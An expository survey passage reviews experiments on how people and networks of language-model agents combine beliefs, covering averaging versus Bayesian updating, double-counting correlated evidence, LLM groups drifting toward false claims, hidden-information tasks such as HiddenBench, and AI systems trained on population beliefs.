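The exact agents in the model also don't expect others to make mistakes. In 58 percent of sessions, at least one person had, by round four, seen guesses that such an agent would consider impossible. Allowing for mistakes would avoid this, but it would turn a one-second calculation for a group of exact agents into one that takes about 377 million years.

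Clans matter beyond the laboratory because people's friends are often friends with one another. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the actual networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60 percent of the time. On average, 20 to 25 percent of the agents got stuck on the wrong guess. Agents get stuck this way only when they exchange coarse messages. If they averaged exact beliefs instead, small changes in beliefs outside a clan would still affect its members. The experiment therefore does not test the theorems about agents who share beliefs.

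### What people know about the network

A person who simply averages neighbors' guesses doesn't need to know the structure of the network. *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (Grimm and Mengel, 2020) tested this by varying how much participants knew. Some knew only who their own neighbors were, some also knew how many links people in the network had, and some saw the entire network. Each group had seven members, arranged in a star, a circle or a kite.

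What participants knew about the network affected how many of them guessed correctly, which is inconsistent with naive averaging. Yet naive averaging matched more of the individual guesses than exact Bayesian reasoning did. Each model predicted only about 25 to 30 percent of the opinions groups settled on. A model can match many individual guesses and still fail to predict the outcome, because each guess influences later ones.

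Grimm and Mengel then estimated a broader class of rules and found that participants partly discount neighbors whose reports are correlated. In the adjusted rule, as Agranov, Gillen and Persitz describe it, a person puts more weight on their own signal when their neighbors are also linked to one another, and divides the remaining weight equally among the neighbors. The rule is much cruder than working out which evidence has been counted twice, but it predicted behavior better than either standard model, including in two further networks.

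The task was unusually hard. Each signal was correct with probability 4/7, and exactly four of the seven participants received correct signals. Even someone who saw all seven signals would have been only 57 percent sure of the truth.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related reports as independent, using computer-generated signals instead of a network of people. Participants used the signals to estimate an unknown number. In one version, they saw four independent signals. In another, they saw one signal directly and three reports, each of which was the average of that signal and one of the others. If the direct signal is 100 and the other three are 200, each report is 150. A participant who works out the original signals and averages them estimates 175, while one who averages the four numbers as shown estimates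 137.5. Many participants neglected the correlation, although they knew how the reports were produced and needed only simple arithmetic to correct for it.

In a network, this mistake can make extra links harmful. Suppose people act one after another, and each announces log-odds equal to their own evidence plus everything they have heard. If each person hears only the previous person, the fourth person counts every signal once. If each person hears everyone before them, the fourth person counts the first signal four times and the second twice. The tenth person counts the first signal 256 times, so an early error is very hard to correct.

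Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested whether people learn less from others' guesses in denser networks. Participants guessed in sequence, using a private signal and the guesses of some of their predecessors. Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy in both sparse and dense networks, but the gain was twice as large in the sparse ones. Models of agents who ignore the correlation between their predecessors' guesses predict this difference, which is hard to reconcile with exact Bayesian reasoning.

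Social learning can do more harm than good. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time guessed after seeing the guesses from previous periods. Exact Bayesian agents would sometimes go against an earlier guess to avoid counting the same evidence more than once, but participants rarely did. On average, they would have done much better using only their own signals.

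*Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015), a field experiment that followed how information spread through conversations, found less double-counting. Information traveled at most two steps from its source and became less accurate along the way. Once the analysis accounted for these losses, the data were more consistent with people remembering where information came from than with people counting it again each time they heard it. This may be because people can mention their sources in conversation, but not when they see only each other's guesses on a screen.

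### Too little weight on what neighbors know

Several experiments have found that people give their neighbors too little weight, which is the opposite of the error people make when they count repeated evidence twice. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz had 833 participants play in groups of 18 on seven networks. Each participant received one signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

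In round one, 92 percent of guesses followed the private signal. In round two, both exact agents and majority followers should adopt the majority guess among themselves and their neighbors. Participants in the majority nearly always kept their guess, but those in the minority switched much less often than they should have. Even in the network where everyone saw everyone else's guesses, only 62 percent of them guessed correctly.

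From round three on, exact agents should often copy a better informed neighbor. In one network, nine people all saw one another, and one of them, the gatekeeper, also saw the remaining nine. The gatekeeper saw all 18 first guesses, so everyone else should have copied the gatekeeper's second guess. Across positions where copying was the best choice, participants kept their guess at least 94 percent of the time if it already matched the neighbor's. If it didn't match, they switched only 21 to 60 percent of the time, depending on position.

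The following table covers 462 third-round guesses for which both models make a clear prediction. It shows how often participants changed their guess.

| | Exact agent would stay | Exact agent would switch |
|---|---|---|
| Majority follower would stay | 1.8% | 32.8% |
| Majority follower would switch | 5.1% | 42.1% |

Participants responded more to the reasons an exact Bayesian agent would have for switching than to the local majority. But even when both the Bayesian and averaging models predicted a switch, fewer than half of participants switched. Adding noise to the Bayesian model, giving more weight to a person's own guess in the averaging model, or mixing the two types didn't fit the data satisfactorily either. These results are evidence against interpreting the estimates of 10 and 50 percent as the share of people who reason like exact Bayesian agents.

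Some of this reluctance might be sensible, since a gatekeeper who sticks to a wrong first guess isn't worth copying. Participants did copy more often after seeing the better informed neighbor change their mind. But Agranov, Gillen and Persitz calculated that in networks with one such central person, gatekeepers and others in that position were responsive enough that copying them was almost always the best choice.

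In a further set of games, the gatekeeper received no private signal, and everyone knew this. With no opinion of their own to defend, gatekeepers avoided more than 70 percent of the errors they had made when their own signal was in the minority, and others copied them more often. The group's results therefore improved when its most central person had less evidence.

Coarse guesses can't be the only reason people underuse others' evidence. In an experiment in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), two participants each drew balls from the same urn, then talked face to face before guessing privately. They split the earnings from one randomly selected guess, so neither had a reason to hide anything. Their guesses still responded 54 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own. *Decomposing Differences in Learning from Private and Social Information*, a trial registered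 for August 2026 to August 2027, is designed to separate three possible causes: a preference for evidence one generated oneself, the difficulty of inferring evidence from actions, and doubts about other people's rationality.

### New signals in every round

In the experiments described so far, participants received all their private evidence at the start. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues gave 606 participants a new signal in each of 20 rounds, and each signal had a 60 percent chance of being right. In the main version with private signals, participants in groups of eight saw one another's guesses after every round.

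Participants in these groups guessed correctly more often than people who saw only their own signals. The advantage was about 5 percentage points in the first half of the game and almost 10 in the second. By round 13 they were more accurate than isolated participants were in round 20. They still did worse than participants who could see everyone's signals.

Groups of four learned as fast as groups of eight when they saw only guesses. When they also saw all the signals, the groups of eight were about 10 percentage points more accurate. This pattern resembles the theoretical limit on how fast agents can learn from actions alone, but that limit concerns the long run. The test is also weak, because group size makes a difference of only 4 percentage points in a simulation of exact agents who care only about the current round. In the last round, their accuracy is 90 percent in groups of eight and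 86 percent in groups of four.

Groups of two may be too small to benefit from social learning. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues report that Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) ran a similar experiment with two players and found no significant improvement when players could see each other's guesses.

In two other versions, all signals were public, so other people's guesses could add no evidence. Participants still did about 5 percentage points better when they also saw the guesses. They often miscounted the balls or misjudged what the count implied, especially when the two colors were almost tied. In those cases they chose the majority color 73 percent of the time without seeing others' guesses and 79 percent of the time when they saw them. Copying helped because other people had already done some of the counting. The comparison is weakened by the fact that all the sessions without guesses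 took place online, while half of those with guesses took place in a laboratory. In the version with guesses, however, the online and laboratory results were very similar.

Participants also departed from Bayes' rule when reading a long series of signals. Under the rule, two red balls and no green ones should count as much as 102 red and 100 green. People seem to find the same lead less convincing as the total number of balls grows. This could slow learning from a long series of signals even for someone who sees all of them.

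### Sharing more than a guess

In two experiments, participants could give more detailed answers than a choice between two options. *An Experiment on Social Learning with Information Sequencing*, by Reshidi, reports preliminary results from 136 participants who estimated an unknown number over 40 rounds. They were in groups of four, connected either in a ring or in a network where everyone saw everyone. All four saw one common signal, and each received one private signal of the same quality. In most games, the private signals arrived one at a time, eight rounds apart.

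If earlier evidence had already spread through the group, an exact agent would give its own signal a weight of 1/2 if it came first, and 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 if it came second, third or fourth. Participants' estimated weights were 0.70, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.61, so they overweighted their own signals and hardly adjusted for what the group had already learned. As a result, the same evidence led to different final estimates depending on when it arrived, as it would in a group of simple averagers. Reshidi concludes that participants were neither Bayesian nor fully mechanical.

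In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) came closer to having people exchange beliefs. Participants had to find out whether two thirds of the fish on their planet were red or two thirds were blue. Over ten trials they occasionally caught a fish, and after each trial they reported their opinion on a seven-point scale from highly confident in blue to highly confident in red.

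One experiment used groups of three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann caught a red fish, then Ben a blue one, then Cara a red one. Ann saw both of the others' reports, and in one version Cara saw Ben's. Cara's red fish then roughly cancels out what she learned from Ben, so she should report a neutral opinion. If Ann treats that opinion as based only on Cara's own catch, she concludes that Cara has caught nothing and that the evidence is one red fish against one blue. If she remembers that Cara saw Ben's report, she can infer the second red fish and should favor the red planet.

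Only 21 people were in Ann's position, one per group. A model that takes reports at face value and tends to stick to its previous answer best described 13 of them (62 percent), while a model that accounts for who heard whom best described 2 (10 percent). In another experiment, 146 participants each interacted with two simulated partners. The first model best described 48 percent of them and the second 24 percent. When three people had to infer for themselves whether Cara could hear Ben, and she could, the two models tied at 29 percent each.

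Accounting for who heard whom can lead to the wrong conclusion if the others don't reason as expected. In that last case, the more sophisticated model assumed that people were rational, and it slightly favored the wrong planet when Fränken and colleagues applied it to real people's reports. The researchers call the naive approach "surprisingly robust", but in the experiments with three people, only 45 to 52 percent of those in Ann's position favored the correct planet at the end.

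### What the designs can test

The convergence theorems for shared beliefs assume that agents keep receiving new private signals and tell one another their probabilities, but none of these experiments meets both conditions.

| Experiment | Group size | Private evidence per person | What people learned from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekhar and colleagues | 7 | One signal | Guesses |
| Grimm and Mengel | 7 | One signal | Guesses |
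| Agranov, Gillen and Persitz | 18 | One signal | Guesses |
| Dasaratha and He | 40, in sequence | One signal | Guesses of some predecessors |
| Enke and Zimmermann | 1 | Several numbers at once | Reports from computers |
| Conlon et al. | 2 | One set of draws | Free conversation |
| Reshidi | 4 | One signal, plus one shared by all | Numerical estimates |
| Fränken and colleagues | 3 | One fish, at an unpredictable time | Confidence on a seven-point scale |
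| Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues | 4 or 8 | 20 signals | Guesses, and in some versions signals |

Experiments with one signal per person can show whether people recognize repeated evidence and how much they trust a better informed neighbor. They can't show whether people eventually learn the truth, because a small group needs a stream of signals to do that. In the 20-round experiment evidence accumulates, but each participant could have learned the truth alone with enough signals, so the experiment tests whether a group speeds up learning, not whether it makes learning possible.

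The coins of agents A and B from the running example would allow a more direct test. Half the participants could toss A's coin and the other half B's, and everyone could report probabilities for the three hypotheses. With one participant of each kind, 20 typical rounds would be enough to distinguish the main theories. Someone who ignored the other person would still give the true hypothesis a probability of about one half. Geometric averaging with equal influence would raise this to 0.76, and exact pooling of all the evidence would raise it to 0.95.

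## Experiments with networks of language models

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers turn it into an agent by giving it a prompt that contains a role, a question and the messages of its neighbors. They don't program in a rule for combining beliefs, so they have to infer from the replies whether the agents average them, reason like Bayesians or do something else.

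### Measuring a model's belief

One method measures a model's belief from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) asks the model for a two-digit percentage and averages all the possible answers, weighted by probability. If a model would answer 70 with probability 0.6 and 90 with probability 0.4, the average is 78, and dividing by 99 gives a belief of 0.79. This avoids the randomness of a single reply, but token probabilities are often not fully available for the largest models.

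In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities of the options "correct", "incorrect" and "neither". They acknowledge that the result may depend on the prompt, that they never changed the order of the options, and that the method can't distinguish a change of belief from mere conformity in the answer.

Agents can also state their probabilities directly. *Consilience* by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) uses this method without assuming that the stated probabilities are accurate or follow from Bayes' rule. Other studies record only an agent's choice, which doesn't show how confident the agent is. Even the probability that an agent picks an option isn't the same as its belief in that option, because an agent that is 60 percent sure of one option and always picks the likelier one will pick it every time.

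If agents exchange free text, a second model can score the opinions in it, but it may misread them. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured this problem by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model only put the number into words and estimated how strongly other agents' comments supported each side. A formula then updated the beliefs. Groups of easily persuaded agents started with an average belief of 0.50 and should have ended near it, but they ended at 0.50 and 0.44 with two models from OpenAI, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small errors in writing and reading added up over many messages.

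### The speed of averaging without its destination

DeGroot's model predicts both how fast agents agree and the opinion they reach. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, using 20 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt specified its starting opinion and how much weight to give its own view. A second model scored every message.

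The agents usually came to agree, at about the predicted speed. In theory, disagreement halves every log 2 / (−log |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix in absolute value. For |λ₂| = 0.8, this is 3.1 rounds. But DeGroot's formula for the consensus correctly predicted whether final opinions were for, neutral or against in only 32 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent by chance. Groups that started out mostly in favor of Bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism tended to end in favor.

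A small pull toward the model's own opinion could explain both results. Suppose agents average as instructed, but then move 5 percent of the way toward an opinion they all absorbed in training, and do this every round. Disagreement would halve in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. Yet after 80 rounds, the starting opinions would have less than 2 percent of the weight in what the agents believe.

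The experiment tests averaging but not learning, because the topics have no agreed correct answer, the starting opinions come from the prompt, not evidence, and the agents receive no evidence later.

### When groups adopt false claims

Dhayalkar used 45 claims with known answers and measured how individual models updated their beliefs before studying groups. The eight models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In each test, a model appeared to have already stated one of seven beliefs and then received one of seven beliefs from a peer, in one of four wordings. Including some tests without a peer, this made 73,080 measurements across all models and claims.

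The influence weight that a model gives a peer is

λ = (new belief − old belief) / (peer's belief − old belief).

Linear averaging requires λ to lie between zero and one, so the new belief must fall between the old belief and the peer's. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of new beliefs fell outside that range. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a peer. When the two beliefs differed by at least 0.30, between 5 and 24 percent of updates moved away from the peer's belief.

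These results rule out linear averaging but not Bayesian reasoning. Suppose two agents start from even odds and receive independent evidence, which brings one to a belief of 0.8 and the other to 0.6. If the first agent then learns the second's belief, it should multiply its own odds of 4 by the second's odds of 1.5, which gives odds of 6, or a belief of 0.86. Its belief moves away from the second agent's because the second agent's evidence also supports the claim.

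The drift in beliefs is stronger evidence against Bayesian reasoning. With the smallest model, an exchange raised the two agents' average belief by 0.23 when the claim was true and by 0.25 when it was false. Most models also weighted a peer differently depending on how the message was worded, whereas most theorems assume fixed weights.

Dhayalkar then ran live groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, and simulated 10,000 agents with a rule fitted to the individual measurements. In the simulations, groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. The live groups gave similar results, with an average final belief in false claims of 0.73 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.79 for Gemma 3, but only 0.14 for Llama 3.1. Changing the model moved this average by up to 0.82, compared with at most 0.11 for changing the network. The live groups discussed only four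 claims, two of them false.

In DeGroot's model, connectivity determines how fast agents agree. When starting beliefs are assigned at random, the expected consensus is their average in any connected network. Dhayalkar found that connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average belief, which is consistent with this model and doesn't show that network structure hardly matters, as Dhayalkar concludes. The results depart more clearly from DeGroot's model in another respect, because the average starting belief also had little effect. For three of the language models, groups reached nearly the same average belief whether they started from an average of 0.3 or 0.7. The agents had no private evidence to pool, so the experiment shows how a shared bias accumulates but doesn't test whether a group can learn.

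### How many endorsements a claim needs

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked a model whether it would adopt a claim after hearing how many of its ten peers had accepted it. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which the model couldn't look up. The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve as endorsements increased. For a plausible claim, it reached one half at 3 endorsements when the peers were experts and at 9.4 when they were unreliable. Less plausible claims needed more endorsements. Agents told to be credulous adopted the claim after one endorsement, while those told to be highly skeptical never did.

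An S-shaped curve doesn't show whether the model is reasoning well, because a Bayesian who treated endorsements as independent evidence would also produce one. Each endorsement would add a fixed amount to the log-odds, and a steady rise in log-odds gives an S-shaped rise in probability. If peers are right 70 percent of the time, a claim that starts at 30 percent reaches even odds after one endorsement, and a claim that starts at 5 percent reaches them after about 3.5.

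The mistake appears once such agents influence one another. In networks of 30 agents, the researchers made some believe the claim at the start. The others had no private evidence, so an agent that adopted the claim because of its neighbors added no new evidence, but the next agent still counted it as another endorsement.

Here the network did affect how far the claim spread. When the chance of wide adoption was neither very high nor very low, the claim reached 67 percent of agents on average in clustered networks and 43 percent in nearly random ones with the same number of links. In Dhayalkar's simulations, each agent heard one random neighbor per round, so several neighbors couldn't reinforce one another at once. Neighbors in a cluster can do so, much as a clan of people who follow the majority can hold on to a wrong guess.

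Agreement was also hard to undo. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added agents that never gave up the claim, until every agent believed it, and then gradually removed the added agents. The other agents kept believing the claim, even when it was implausible.

### When agents take in only part of what they hear

An agent with many neighbors may use only a few of their messages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish the messages available to an agent from those that influence it. A source's influence weight is proportional to s^(1/β), where s is the agent's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's prominence in the network, and β measures how widely the agent spreads its attention.

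Suppose an agent is equally exposed to three sources with prominences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If β is 1, the weights equal the prominences. The most prominent source gets 91 percent of the weight if β is 0.3 and 43 percent if β is 3.

Liu and colleagues assume that each agent starts with one independent estimate and calculate how many equally weighted estimates the consensus is worth. With narrow attention focused on the same pair of agents, the answer is at most eight, however large the group. With very wide attention and two-way links, it is

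(sum of all agents' numbers of links)² / (sum of the squares of those numbers).

This equals the number of agents only if every agent has the same number of links. Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the weight of any source that receives more than its share of attention, until all sources have equal influence.

In tests with language models, agents herded when their attention was narrow and reached better group answers when it was wide. The researchers set the width of attention by choosing which messages each agent saw, so the tests show the effects of narrow attention but don't measure how narrow a model's attention is when it sees every message. As in DeGroot's model, agents receive no new evidence after the start. They also stay anchored to their first estimates, which limits how far live agents can depart from the theory but also prevents them from fully adopting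 what others know.

### Many copies of one model

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n agents all have correlation r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 5.0. Adding agents does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

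Savcisens and colleagues compared groups of identical models with groups of different models. Each group had 48 agents that judged 20 statements about medicines, such as the claim that terbutaline treats asthma. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw how many of its neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. In the simplest version, all agents used the same Llama 3 model and the same role, so they gave the same answer from the start and had nothing to learn from one another.

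Giving copies of the model different roles, such as physician or mathematician, made individual agents change their beliefs more often but had no significant effect on agreement. However, in 65 percent of these runs, all agents started out in agreement. Using the original model alongside 14 versions further trained in fields such as medicine or chemistry made a much larger difference. On average, 70 percent of agents initially shared the most common belief, and this share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Matching the roles to the training made no detectable difference, and the type of network had only a small effect.

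Of these network studies, this one comes closest to having agents with different information. But the researchers measured agreement and influence, not whether the final belief was correct. They also didn't control which agents had evidence about which statement, and no new evidence arrived during the discussion.

### Tasks that need everyone's evidence

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, controlled which facts each agent knew. Their test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which all agents know some facts and only one agent knows each of the others. The shared facts favor a wrong answer, but all the facts together support the right one.

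In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Someone who knows all four facts can rule out West City and East Town and choose North Hill.

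Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent in groups and 98 percent as a single agent with all the facts. On the three tasks that people also attempted, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4 percent.

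To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated in 18 of the tasks. The table shows how often two of the models were right.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two key facts and question the leading answer | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Agents must reveal all their facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

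The agents could use the evidence once they had it, but they often agreed on an answer before sharing the evidence with each other. This was partly because they weren't told that others had different facts. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents this raised their accuracy only from 23 to 37 percent, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 47 percent. Larger groups gained less from discussion, but this comparison used only a few tasks, which differed between group sizes.

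Babu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. In fixed rounds of discussion, groups built on DeepSeek V4 Pro were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for single agents with all the facts. They then added a controller that tracks how uncertain, divided and repetitive the discussion is. At each turn, it prompts one agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a fact not yet mentioned. With the best version of the controller, average accuracy across 12 models rose from 26 to 83 percent, and groups built on DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every task. Accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer call on agents that had spoken little.

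HiddenBench is designed in a way that comes close to global identifiability but doesn't guarantee it, because that condition concerns each agent's own evidence. In the evacuation task, the high river and the dam are each weak evidence against the bridge, and they are decisive only in combination, as in the matching coins example. Agents who exchanged only probabilities might therefore never find the answer. For most tasks, the evidence that no agent can succeed alone is that GPT-4.1, given one agent's facts, was right at most 20 percent of the time. Agents also receive their facts only once, and the likelihoods they attach to those facts are unknown. None of these experiments tests the central case of the convergence theorems, in which agents with different blind spots keep receiving private signals.

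### Adding a Bayesian calculation

Designers can have an ordinary program, instead of the language model, update an agent's beliefs. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, use the model only to extract information from text. For a product review, it answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the review mentions a defect. The program then updates the agent's belief by Bayes' rule, using the probability of each of the 16 combinations of answers for good and bad products.

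These agents receive new private evidence and use it correctly, but they act in sequence and see mainly one another's actions. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that they eventually herd, as people do in the standard economic models, even if each agent also sees a fixed number of its predecessors' observations. In one simulation, the agents judged how hateful a user's posts were. When they started with a probability of 0.52 that the user was harmless, they wrongly settled on "harmless" for all but one of the higher levels of hatefulness. Agents can delay herding by revealing their observations for longer, but they lose some privacy.

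Jain and Krishnamurthy also argue that ordinary language models behave like Bayesian agents with limited attention. Their test checks whether some preferences and some cost of attention could explain a model's choices. This requirement is weak because even an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can pass. The test doesn't establish that the model has correct likelihoods or recognizes repeated evidence, both of which the learning theorems for exact Bayesian agents require.

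### An AI system trained on a population's beliefs

People can also influence one another through an AI system that learns from what they write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to DeGroot's model. This is a theoretical study, not an experiment. In each period, the system's output a and person i's belief pᵢ change as follows:

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σⱼ αⱼ × pⱼ(t)

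pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × pⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t).

The training weight αⱼ is the share of the training data that reflects person j's beliefs, and Tᵢⱼ is the influence weight that person i gives person j. Here βᵢ measures how much person i relies on the system, not the width of attention. A high ρ means the system updates slowly. Each person starts with one signal, and all the signals are equally informative, so the ideal consensus is their plain average.

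Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, so its signals should have two thirds of the weight. People are h times as likely to have links within their own group as across groups. The table shows the majority's share of the final consensus when ρ is 0.5.

| | h = 5, reliance of 0.2 | h = 40, reliance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 67% | 67% |
| No AI system | 76% | 79% |
| 90 percent of training weight on the majority | 82% | 89% |
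| Equal training weight on both groups | 64% | 52% |

Equal training weights help in the first column, where they remove the majority's excess influence and leave its share slightly below the ideal. In the second column, they overcorrect so much that the result is worse than with no AI system.

Designers usually don't know exactly how divided a population is or how much each group will rely on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that improve the consensus across a range of cases. They prove that if the system updates faster than some threshold, practically no such weights exist. A fast system closely tracks current beliefs, which already reflect the divisions in the network and the system's own earlier output. A slower system uses a longer history of beliefs, which weakens this feedback, so a range of training weights improves the consensus in all the cases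 considered.

Local systems improve beliefs about every topic, compared with having no system, if each covers one topic, learns only from the group with direct evidence about it, and has most influence in that group. Replacing them with one global system makes beliefs about at least one topic worse.

The results depend on people receiving no new evidence. If people kept receiving private signals and updated on them by Bayes' rule before averaging, the AI system would act like one more agent without evidence of its own. Jadbabaie and colleagues' theorem for linear averaging would then still guarantee that everyone learns the truth if its other conditions hold, although the system could slow learning.
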